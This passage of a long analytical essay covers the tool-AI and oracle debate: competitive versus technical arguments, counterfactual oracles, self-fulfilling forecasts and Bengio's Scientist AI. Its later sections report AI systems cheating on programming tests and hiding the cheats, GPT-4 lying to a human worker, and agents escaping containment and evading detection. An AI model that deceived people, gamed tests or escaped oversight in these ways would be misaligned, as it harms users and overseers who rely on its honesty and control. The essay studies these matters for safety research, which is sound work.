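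Karnofsky also anticipated the reply that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before competing teams did. He wrote that this argument, even if correct, had "very different implications" from the institute's position. A programmer who releases an agent to win is already ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendly AI. The sensible remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching such systems. The distinction between the two claims was therefore part of the tool AI debate from the beginning.

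### Yudkowsky's technical reply

Yudkowsky answered within two months. Part of his reply examined a program that Karnofsky had sketched a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. In the version that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, the program turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. It then predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the action whose outcome scores highest.

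Yudkowsky found four components that the sketch named or assumed without specifying how they would work:

- The program has to understand what the user wants well enough to score outcomes correctly.
- It needs a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions.
- It needs a way to plan without examining every possible action. Google Maps itself does not check every route, and for general problems the number of possible plans is far larger.
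- It has to explain its recommendation in terms that a person can understand and check.

He illustrated the planning problem with the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new software. A tool that outdid them would also have to do original research and write its own code, so it would be much more formidable than a route finder.

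Explanation is no easier. The chess computer Deep Blue's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. They could require the tool to give only plans they can understand, but Yudkowsky thought such requirements would go wrong in other ways.

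One of Yudkowsky's examples came from a reader. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will react by committing suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. The program has only displayed an answer, and the answer may even be accurate, since a prediction can help make itself true. Yudkowsky used the example to show what can happen if designers score answers by how accurately the user understands the predictions. If they score only the final outcome, the program may tell the user something false when that leads to a good score.

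He argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and that a safe program needs a mathematical specification, which nobody had supplied. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain. A careful builder with no rivals would still need the specification, so the objection is technical by the lone-builder test. This need also explains why he thought the builders of a tool would need nearly the same specialists as the builders of an agent.

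Only one passage in the reply deals much with incentives. Karnofsky had argued that nearly all software can run as a tool and usually does. Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer does not ask permission to reallocate its memory, and that trading programs place orders within microseconds. Requiring human approval is often too burdensome or adds too little. He used these examples to deny that tools were the obvious way to build AI, which is a separate question from whether tools would be safe. Others soon gave incentives a larger role in the argument.

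### From unsafe tools to inevitable agents

Tallinn had combined the two lines of thought a year earlier. When Karnofsky asked which part of his sketch was worrying, Tallinn named the function that makes predictions. In the same email, he asked whether groups with rival programs would face "enormous strategic pressure" to make their own the most powerful, reduce the time it spent waiting for people, and sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but did not think it very relevant. He expected the first reckless person with such a program to win, and he doubted that a greedy or malicious user would be interested in Friendly AI research.

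Some readers of Karnofsky's essay went further. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread on his proposal, one commenter predicted that people would hand over more and more decisions to agents because agents would be fast and capable. Another thought somebody would eventually build an agent no matter how many alternatives existed or how much safer they were, and compared agreeing to build only tools with asking the world's scientists not to build the atomic bomb.

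A third participant answered that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb or a bomb able to crack the planet. The commenter admitted overgeneralising, but replied that destroying the planet would benefit nobody, whereas AI promised something immensely valuable. This argument is about human motives, and it would be just as strong if every tool were perfectly safe.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, made the competitive argument most concisely in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He imagined six teams careful enough to build only tools and a seventh that builds an agent and destroys the world. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed that tools alone would be enough. He also repeated Yudkowsky's technical objections but kept them separate from this scenario, so a reader could accept either argument and reject the other.

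In later writing the competitive argument often appears by itself. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tools would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. *AGI isn't just a technology* endorses Gwern's arguments and calls it implausible that people will collectively stop short of building agents. A reader who starts with these texts could easily conclude that tool AI had failed as an engineering proposal, but these arguments are about what people will choose to build.

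### MacDermott's charge

In January 2024 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott commented that there was "a bit of a motte and bailey" in discussions of AI risk. The term comes from a type of medieval castle, where people preferred to live in the bailey, a courtyard that was hard to defend, and retreated to the motte, a fortified mound, during an attack. In an argument, the bailey is an ambitious claim, and the motte is a safer claim that the speaker defends instead when challenged. Once the challenge has passed, the speaker returns to the ambitious claim as if they had defended it.

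According to MacDermott, the ambitious claim is that "building safe non-agentic AI is difficult" and the fallback is that "somebody else will surely build agentic AI". He asked whether anyone had a really compelling argument for the ambitious claim. If nobody did, he thought an excellent plan would be to build an oracle and ask it how to avoid the danger from other people's agents.

The first person to reply in the thread did almost exactly what he had described, quoting Gwern's summary of why agents would outcompete tools. MacDermott asked whether this wasn't a central example of the fallback, and the commenter apologised for misreading him.

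MacDermott then looked for the best reading of the argument he had been offered. Perhaps it showed that building a safe non-agentic system *before somebody else builds an agent* is difficult, because agents are more capable. This is the earlier claim about relative speed, that the leader needs more time than its lead allows. He thought it might well be true, though it might also be false, since misalignment could make agents less useful or the training that produces them could prove harder. Either way, he wrote, it has "importantly different strategy implications" from the claim that non-agentic AI is hard to make safe.

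Someone who thinks the oracle itself is unsafe should want research on training and testing it, and should not rely on its advice in the meantime. If they instead think it is safe but too slow or too weak to compete, they might use it at once to design a safe agent or to plan an agreement that holds other developers back. More work on the oracle's honesty would then add little.

Other replies took up the ambitious claim directly. One held that nobody knows exactly what to build, because it is hard to say what should happen inside the program between a user typing a question and reading the answer. MacDermott suggested joining a large predictive model to a component trained to answer questions. He conceded that people still lacked a training signal that rewards truth over telling users what they want to hear, but he thought that other hard parts of alignment, such as deceptive systems, seem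 to disappear in a system that is not an agent. Another reply raised self-fulfilling predictions, but MacDermott found its scenario far-fetched. These exchanges addressed whether a safe oracle is difficult to build, though they did not settle it.

Readers can also mistake an argument about competition for one about technical difficulty. Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, listed the technical and competitive objections separately and set out to answer only the competitive one. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to build an oracle that is not secretly an agent. Byrnes explained that he was assuming a solution to that problem and disputing the view that safe oracles are not worth pursuing because they cannot compete.

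MacDermott's charge describes the debate as a whole better than it describes its leading participants. Yudkowsky defended the ambitious claim at length in 2012, and Muehlhauser stated both claims openly. A group isn't evasive just because its members have different reasons for the same conclusion. The castle analogy is also imperfect, because a fallback is normally a weaker version of the ambitious claim, but here neither claim follows from the other. Safe tools might be impossible to build even if everyone refrained from building agents, or easy to build even if a dozen companies built agents anyway.

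Both claims support the same practical conclusion, that people should not count on tool AI to keep them safe. Anyone defending only that conclusion can fairly use both. But saying that a rival will build an agent does not show whether a tool can be made safe.

A more recent answer shows that the evidence can be hard to sort. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives both reasons under separate headings: engineers cannot make AI systems docile tools just by wanting to, and companies are trying to build agents because customers and investors want them. Part of the technical evidence is that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing code that returned the expected test results without solving the problem.

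The cheating is good evidence that Anthropic could not make the model do exactly what the company intended. It is weaker evidence about oracles, because the model was working as a programming agent at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training any system to be more effective will tend to make it behave more like an agent. If they are right, the example is relevant to tools as well. But their prediction needs its own evidence, and commercial demand for agents is not evidence for it.

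### Two slips outside the tool AI debate

People also answer doubts about safety by pointing to a competitor. In September 2026, The News International reported in *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), a questioner asked President Trump whether he would support slowing AI development because of fears about cybersecurity and safety. He gave "China" as his reason not to, and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." This reply is relevant to the downsides of slowing down, but it gives no reason to think that the systems are safe. It also assumes that the winner will control what it has built, which people worried about alignment doubt.

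The same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the United States could slow down only to the extent that China would not catch up. He had led a call for the industry to slow its pace. Amodei, too, appealed to competition, but he used it to limit how much caution he recommended and still worried about safety.

An older example comes from Muehlhauser's reply to Karnofsky, who had objected that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would probably end in disaster. Muehlhauser answered that anything short of an all-out attempt to build one would be "even worse", because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. That follows only if somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway. The premise may be true, and Muehlhauser argued for it elsewhere in the essay, but it does not make the Friendly design any less dangerous. He agreed with Karnofsky that the design problem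 was very hard.

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears. In this argument, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot slow down. Even if every step is correct, the argument shows only that America is in serious trouble. Going faster would help only on some further assumption, for instance that American developers are more likely than Chinese ones to keep control of such a machine, or that they would spend a lead on safety. Thompson himself objects to the step about China, because people in the industry often tell him that they are not experts on the country just before relying on that step.

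The opposite slip is to answer "why not stop?" with "we are solving alignment". In *SIAI critique*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes an early example from the Singularity Institute. In one document, the institute predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". The safeguard it named instead was that "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who would be the most likely to handle the problems of Friendly AI.

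The prediction about Congress addresses the question of stopping. The remark about bright researchers addresses only whether they could solve the problem, not whether their employers would wait for the solution or use it. Hibbard made a similar objection. He thought it dangerous to trust individuals' good intentions, and he expected powerful and wealthy people and institutions to try to turn the technology to their own advantage.

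Tallinn gave a subtler answer of this kind to Karnofsky, who had said that he was more worried about a person using a powerful oracle to take over the world than about the oracle itself. Tallinn accepted that research on Friendly AI would probably not help much once such an oracle existed, but argued that it could make it more likely that a Friendly AI came first. This technical plan could address Karnofsky's worry about human conduct if the Friendly AI could restrain later users, but it works only if its careful builders win the race against careless ones.

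### A test with numbers

A simple formula shows when it matters which claim an argument supports. Let *H* be the probability that nobody finds a safe method in time. Let *A* be the probability that, in that case, someone builds the system anyway. Let *B* be the probability that someone builds an unsafe system although a safe method exists. Then

*Risk* = *H* × *A* + (1 − *H*) × *B*.

In the formula, every unsafe system leads to catastrophe. This overstates the danger, since people might detect an unsafe system in time or survive what it does. The values below are illustrations, not estimates.

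| | *H* | *A* | *B* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Complete technical solution | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| *A* and *B* both halved | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Both changes together | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

At the starting point, cases in which nobody has a safe method contribute 0.4 to the risk, and cases in which somebody ignores one contribute 0.1. A complete technical solution removes the first kind of case, but it lowers the risk to 0.2 rather than 0.1, because *B* applies all the time once a method is certain to exist. Restraining builders reduces the danger whether or not a method exists. If restraint halves both *A* and *B*, it always halves the total risk.

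A complete solution lowers the risk by *H* × (*A* − *B*), which here is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If builders would be as likely to ignore a safe method as to go ahead when none exists, *A* and *B* are equal and the solution does not lower the risk.

Suppose someone starts from these values and then hears a convincing argument that companies will build agents even if safe tools are available. They should raise *B*, say to 0.6. If they take the argument as further evidence that AI is hard to make safe, they will raise *H* instead, say to 0.9.

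| | Risk now | After a complete technical solution | After halving *A* and *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response: *H* = 0.5, *A* = 0.8, *B* = 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Mistaken response: *H* = 0.9, *A* = 0.8, *B* = 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The two people are about equally worried and may not notice that they disagree. But the one who made the mistake expects a technical solution to remove almost three quarters of the danger, while the other expects it to remove about a seventh. This difference illustrates MacDermott's point about strategy.

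The formula also helps assess the reply that researchers are solving alignment. Suppose their progress has lowered *H* to 0.1. With *A* and *B* at their original values, the risk is 0.08 + 0.18, or 0.26. More than two thirds of that comes from people who could have used a safe method and did not. Progress in research is a reason to worry less overall, but it then matters more who will use the results. One company's assurance tells us little about *A* and *B*, because they depend on the least careful builder able to make such a system. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that OpenAI's pace must depend on safety and not on business pressure, but another developer may not follow that rule even if OpenAI does.

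Whether Muehlhauser is right to reply that not trying is worse depends on how trying affects *A*. If nobody works on the problem, *H* is 1 and the risk equals *A*, which is 0.8. If an effort lowers *H* only to 0.9, the risk falls to 0.74, so the effort is worth making. But Karnofsky feared that the institute's arguments, if people accepted them, would increase the risk by encouraging a focus on agents. If the same effort also raised *A* to 0.9, the risk would be 0.83, and not trying would have been better.

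As this example suggests, the three quantities affect one another. *H* concerns finding a method *in time*, so an agreement that gives researchers longer lowers *H* as well as *A* and *B*. The table above may therefore understate the value of coordination. A method that requires few extra resources lowers *B* as well as *H*. MacDermott's plan depends on such a link, because an oracle that gave good advice about restraining other developers would be a technical success that also reduced *B*. *A* measures more than competition, since it includes builders with no rivals who wrongly believe that their system is safe.

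It can still be legitimate to use both claims, provided the speaker says openly that people would fail either way, because somebody would go ahead if there were no safe method and somebody would ignore a safe method if there were one. The risk lies between *A* and *B* whatever the value of *H*, so someone who shows that both are at least 0.6 has shown that the risk is at least 0.6, without settling how hard alignment is. Each half of the argument needs its own evidence, and it is a mistake to count support for one claim as support for the other. For example, a listener makes this mistake by becoming more confident that oracles would deceive their users after seeing a demonstration that agents are more profitable.

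However, the claims are not symmetrical. There is a serious risk if *B* is high enough, even when safe AI is easy to build. But if *H* is 1 and *A* is 0, there is no risk, because technical difficulty harms no one unless somebody builds the AI. An argument from difficulty therefore always needs a further premise about why someone would build it anyway.

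## Could an AI that only answers questions be made safe?

The lone-builder test turns MacDermott's 2024 challenge into the question of why an oracle might still be dangerous even if its builder is careful. The best answers describe problems with what training rewards, and extra time alone does not fix those problems.

### Truth and effects

MacDermott gave his own case for oracles in a 2025 online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he co-wrote. He argued that powerful agents are worrying because "their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes", even if people try to prevent those outcomes. An agent's output therefore has to depend on what people are about to do, while an oracle's answer depends on a standard such as truth, which stays the same however people respond.

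Suppose a driver asks whether a bridge will hold a 40-tonne lorry. An agent with the goal of getting the lorry across would do best to reassure a nervous driver and to say nothing that might slow a reckless one. An oracle gives both drivers the same probability and leaves them to decide whether to cross. The oracle can still be wrong, but there is no reason for its mistakes to consistently favour one outcome, as an agent's misleading statements would.

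A commenter replied that an oracle can behave like an agent if it produces plans and people follow them. For example, people might ask it what code to put in a robot and then load that code. MacDermott agreed that people could use an oracle to create an agent in this way, or by connecting it to a program that acts on each answer and reports back to get the next one. He thought the connected program could easily become dangerous but found a written plan much less worrying. He rejected the stronger claim that anyone who acts on an oracle's answers has in effect built an agent. The commenter still found plans only "plausibly but not certainly less worrying".

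The safety of such an AI depends greatly on how people phrase their questions. "Will this plan work?" has a true answer, but to answer "Which plan would work best?" the AI must compare plans by their effects, which is how an agent chooses what to do. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argued that the best plan makes the most effective use of the resources of the AI's owner, and that the AI itself is the most powerful of these. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a series of sensible steps that lead the owner to consult the AI about everything.

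One critic objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that never stops. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" ends the calculation but does not limit what the plan does once people carry it out. Armstrong's argument is weaker against an oracle that only estimates whether a given statement is true, since that oracle does not rank plans. A careful builder can accept this restriction, though it makes the oracle less useful.

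### Answers that please, and knowledge that stays hidden

An oracle's answers follow the truth only if its training rewards truth, and people often cannot tell whether an answer is true. When people rate a model's answers, training strengthens whatever they approve of. An entrepreneur may give top marks to an answer that calls their weak business plan brilliant. Researchers call the resulting tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

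*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded, links sycophancy with agency. A model that learns to please comes to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, in the minimal sense that those consequences influence the outputs. A sycophantic oracle is therefore less of an oracle, because its answer depends on how the user will react.

Builders can replace some ratings with recorded facts that do not depend on anyone's approval, such as whether it rained yesterday, what a program printed or whether a proof is valid. But many questions have no recorded answer, including what a politician privately intends or whether an untried medicine would have worked.

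In 2021 Christiano and colleagues described the resulting problem as *eliciting latent knowledge*. A model may represent a fact internally and still report something else. Suppose a model has learned to predict what a security camera in a vault will show, and in doing so has learned to track the gold. Its builders now train it to answer "Is the gold there?", using cases in which they know the answer. The model could answer correctly in all of these cases by reporting either whether the gold is there or what a person watching the camera would conclude.

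The two habits give different answers only in cases such as a thief taping a photograph over the lens. The builders cannot supply the right answer in these cases because the photograph fools them too, and adding more ordinary examples does not help. No complete solution exists, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), and their design addresses only part of the problem.

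### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even an oracle that reports exactly what it expects can do harm, because publishing a forecast can change what happens. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month if its depositors stay calm. They stay calm as long as the published forecast is below 20%. At 20% or above, so many withdraw their money that the chance of failure rises to 99%.

The oracle's training penalises it by the square of the difference between its forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. If the forecast is *p* and the actual chance of failure is *q*, the average penalty is

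*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.0925 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.0900 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.2500 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Forecasts of a 10% and a 99% chance that the bank will fail would both be accurate once published. But the average penalty for the 99% forecast is about nine times smaller, because the outcome is less uncertain when the bank is almost sure to fail. Training on published forecasts would therefore favour the forecast that makes the bank fail, although nobody gave the system a goal that involves banks.

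Isolating an AI does not prevent harm that comes through its answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) counts such harm among the fundamental problems with oracles, and notes that it could arise even in a system unaware of its own situation.

Training rewards self-fulfilling forecasts if people read a prediction and act on it before training the system on whether it came true. In the 2024 discussion, MacDermott proposed removing this reward by having nobody look at the predictions used for training until their outcomes are settled.

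A commenter objected that a superintelligent system could work out that such forecasts exist without seeing one in training. In the commenter's scenario, an oracle completing a text considers the possibility that a hostile AI has taken over and filled the solar system with completions designed to corrupt it. These would outnumber all other completions, so the oracle predicts one, reads its own output and becomes the hostile AI. MacDermott found this scenario far-fetched. It requires a predictor that takes a very strange hypothesis seriously, whereas the bank example requires only a badly chosen training signal.

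### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the same idea into a design, the *counterfactual oracle*. They assumed the worst about the system: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it seeks reward, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. The procedure has four steps:

1. People ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle produces an answer.
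2. A random process decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* is the accuracy score and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Manipulation earns the oracle nothing, because an answer can influence people only if they read it, and *I* is then 0. The oracle earns most by giving the value it would expect *if nobody saw the answer*, which is 10% for the bank above. When people read that figure, they stay calm, and the forecast is right.

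Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 (4.2 + 3.6) after a public forecast of 6, whereas a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true (4.2 + 6.3). The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden but not when they were published, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn without a published forecast.

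That is a drawback for an investor, but it can be useful when the forecast is meant as a warning. Suppose a second bank has an 80% chance of failing unless the central bank lends to it, which would cut the chance to 5%. The central bank lends only if the forecast is at least 50%. No published forecast can be accurate, because any forecast high enough to bring the loan lowers the chance to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 80%. A counterfactual oracle answers 80%, the central bank lends, and the real chance of failure falls to 5%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. It also describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model.

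The design has practical limits. A machine must be able to score the answer after an erasure, so the question has to be precise. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. People must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people act on the second one's answer, which restores the influence the erasure was meant to remove. The scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate.

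Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that its builders consider safe. If the list is "yes" and "no", the oracle is unlikely to manipulate anyone with either answer. But people always see the answer, so the oracle can still make a forecast come true, for instance by naming a share that investors then rush to buy.

A longer answer may be unsafe even if it is split between oracles. Suppose builders trust messages of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer to choose among 1,024 possibilities. If they ask two oracles for half the answer each and cannot check the first half separately, the combined answer could be dangerous even though each half is harmless alone.

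Both designs control the system's incentives, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the system responds to those incentives. If training has given an oracle some other goal, it could use the answers that people do read to pursue that goal, regardless of its score.

### Goals inside a predictor

Training a neural network means searching for settings that make its errors small, and the resulting network may itself perform a search. For instance, a system that predicts a chess grandmaster's next move needs some way of finding good moves. If it gives a bishop move a 70% chance, it is still only predicting, because its score doesn't depend on whether the grandmaster wins. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the worry that training could produce a system that uses such a search to pursue a goal of its own.

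Testing might not reveal such a system, any more than it would reveal the influence-seekers in Christiano's account.

Bengio's Scientist AI is designed to make such goals unlikely to arise. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three parts: the actions available to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence. The design limits the first two and lets intelligence grow.

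The 2025 proposal combined a model of the world, which generates causal theories, with a system that uses those theories to answer questions. It could only calculate probabilities, although its designers discussed how agency might still emerge. The 2026 version that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe has more components.

### How Scientist AI would work

The first component is the training data. Software would sort every record as either a fact or a *communication act*. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results count as facts. Everything else is a communication act, a record that somebody said something at a certain time and place. If the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data would record only that the society said so. Bengio and colleagues specify what this sorting must achieve but do not yet supply an algorithm.

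The *Predictor* takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad, neutral assumptions and updating correctly on all the data. Whenever the data record that someone claimed X, training also makes the Predictor estimate whether X is true. If residents, newspapers and insurers in one town all mention a flood, a real flood explains their remarks better than a separate cause for each. Users can then ask about the flood itself rather than what people would say about it.

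An *Explainer* proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true, and the system averages over several sets of statements. This partly addresses the problem of hidden knowledge, because auditors can read the statements and training penalises reasons that do not support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could still hold beliefs that are never expressed in sentences.

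Ordinary program code, called the *scaffold*, decides what to release. It first uses the Predictor as a *guardrail*, comparing the risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor's estimate is 55%. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds it. This method depends on silence being the safe choice, which it would not be for a flood warning.

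The most important safety rule, *consequence invariance*, is that nothing in training may reward a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of past records, so influencing events cannot improve its score. It can still estimate the effects of publishing an answer. If builders later record the actual effects, they may add them only to the data for a new training run.

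Even if the predictions are honest, the scaffold's designers still have important decisions to make. For the first bank, the Predictor would find that forecasts of 10% and 99% both come true if published. The scaffold could then choose 10% because it does less harm, using a rule that auditors can inspect. The second bank is harder, because no forecast remains true once published. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as one option for such cases, releasing the forecast that comes closest. The closest whole percentage is 49%, which is too low to bring the loan, so the bank would probably fail. It would be better to ask the Predictor for the risk of failure if no forecast is published, and to give the central bank that figure, which is 80%.

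### The safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen threshold. They sort all possible Predictors into groups by how far they fall short of the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. *C* is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a group. Then

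chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

For example, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the result depends on whether *C* and *R* are small.

The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users through 100 critical messages each, the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 messages in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

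Real errors may be far from independent. If one misunderstanding of how vulnerable people write caused all 10,000 mistakes, and 1% of Predictors shared it, *R* would be 1%. The theorem does not require independence, and Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative. They also accept that dangerous Predictors would be less rare if harmful errors matched the ways Predictors commonly differ.

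The argument for a small *C* is that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. Neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly. Researchers could show that *R* is not small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but failing to find them would not prove that *R* is small.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal reasoner's estimate of harm, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. The paper is theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues leave tests of its main assumptions to future work.

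### Does skill bring drives?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect effective systems to become agent-like, and doubt that builders can make an AI capable without also giving it drives. One reason they give in the If Anyone Builds It supplement is that longer tasks require more initiative. This argument can be extended to an AI that only answers questions, because answering a hard question is also a hard task. To find a cure for a disease, a system has to choose which ideas to pursue, notice dead ends and try something else. Training that strengthens these habits might produce a system that also pursues its aims in other ways.

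Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold, rather than the Predictor, can search databases, run simulations and pass on the results, under rules that people can read. If a learned component chooses the searches, its training should reward better predictions and never effects on the world. They warn that training the Predictor itself through interaction and feedback would bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

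The disagreement is about whether this division of labour still works for very hard questions. Something has to choose which of a million possible experiments to run, and a fixed program may choose badly. A learned component that chose well would be pursuing better predictions, and extra computers would help with that goal, as with most others. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this to cause trouble. Bengio and colleagues can answer that the component was never rewarded for acquiring computers and that the guardrail checks its proposals. Their theorem does not settle the disagreement, because it covers only the Predictor and not an agent built around it.

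### What today's language models show

Companies train language models in two broad stages. First, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Then it learns from ratings and from success at tasks, including some that involve taking actions.

The first stage of training gives some support to the case for oracles, because it teaches a model a great deal about the world without rewarding it for changing anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* classes a model at this stage as not goal-directed. But predicting text is different from predicting what is true. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models told to say "I don't know" often invent an answer, apparently because an invented answer looks more like the text they learned from. Human writing also contains lies, schemes and fear of death, and Bengio and colleagues think that models can pick up human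 drives by imitating it. Both problems are reasons not to use an ordinary language model as an oracle, and they are why Scientist AI separates facts from claims.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples shows how little it can take to get agent-like behaviour. In a test, OpenAI's GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines. Testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The testers supplied the task, so the episode is weak evidence of a lasting goal. It better supports a commenter's point to MacDermott that people can draw agency out of a system by the way they use it.

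Evidence from the second stage favours Yudkowsky and Soares more clearly. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it hid its programming cheats in different files, which suggests that it partly understood what they wanted. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes more serious incidents from 2026, in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Bengio and Yudkowsky agree that training systems to act can produce unwanted goals. These cases do not show whether a system trained only to predict would develop such goals as it became more capable.

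LawZero's own experiments on language models give builders another reason for caution. It reports a study of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. While a model processed a passage, researchers disturbed its internal activity at one sentence, either by switching off some of the signals or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence it was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart.

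This matters for honesty because some developers switch off signals in the same way during training. A model that detected this might be able to tell training from ordinary use and could then behave well only in training. The study shows that models can detect such a cue, but it doesn't show that any model has used one to deceive people.

A more direct test would be to retrain an existing language model on statements sorted into facts and claims, using Scientist AI's training target. Bengio and colleagues suggest this experiment as a source of evidence, although they would not start the real Predictor from an ordinary language model. If the retrained model answered hard questions as well as before and deceived people less, that would support their view that an AI can have skill without drives. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the drives to return as the questions became harder.

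## How much would a builder give up by choosing the safer system?

Even if a careful builder can make a safe oracle, other developers may not want one that costs more or does less than an agent. When the difference is close to zero, competition gives them little reason to choose the agent. The larger the difference, the more restraint they need, whether from conscience, law or a treaty.

The claim that safety is technically difficult is partly a claim about how much a builder would give up by choosing the safer system. As long as nobody knows how to make a powerful system safe, the only safe choice is not to build it, and the builder gives up everything the system would have been worth. If a method works but takes years or weakens the product, the builder gives up only that time or performance. The danger then depends on whether every developer will accept that loss.

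The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* says that the idea of an alignment tax came from Yudkowsky and that Christiano popularised the term. It adds that companies see this tax differently before and after an accident. A company that has had an accident may wish it had paid for more testing, but beforehand it is easy to imagine a faster rival, and the precautions may turn out to be unnecessary.

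### Christiano's model

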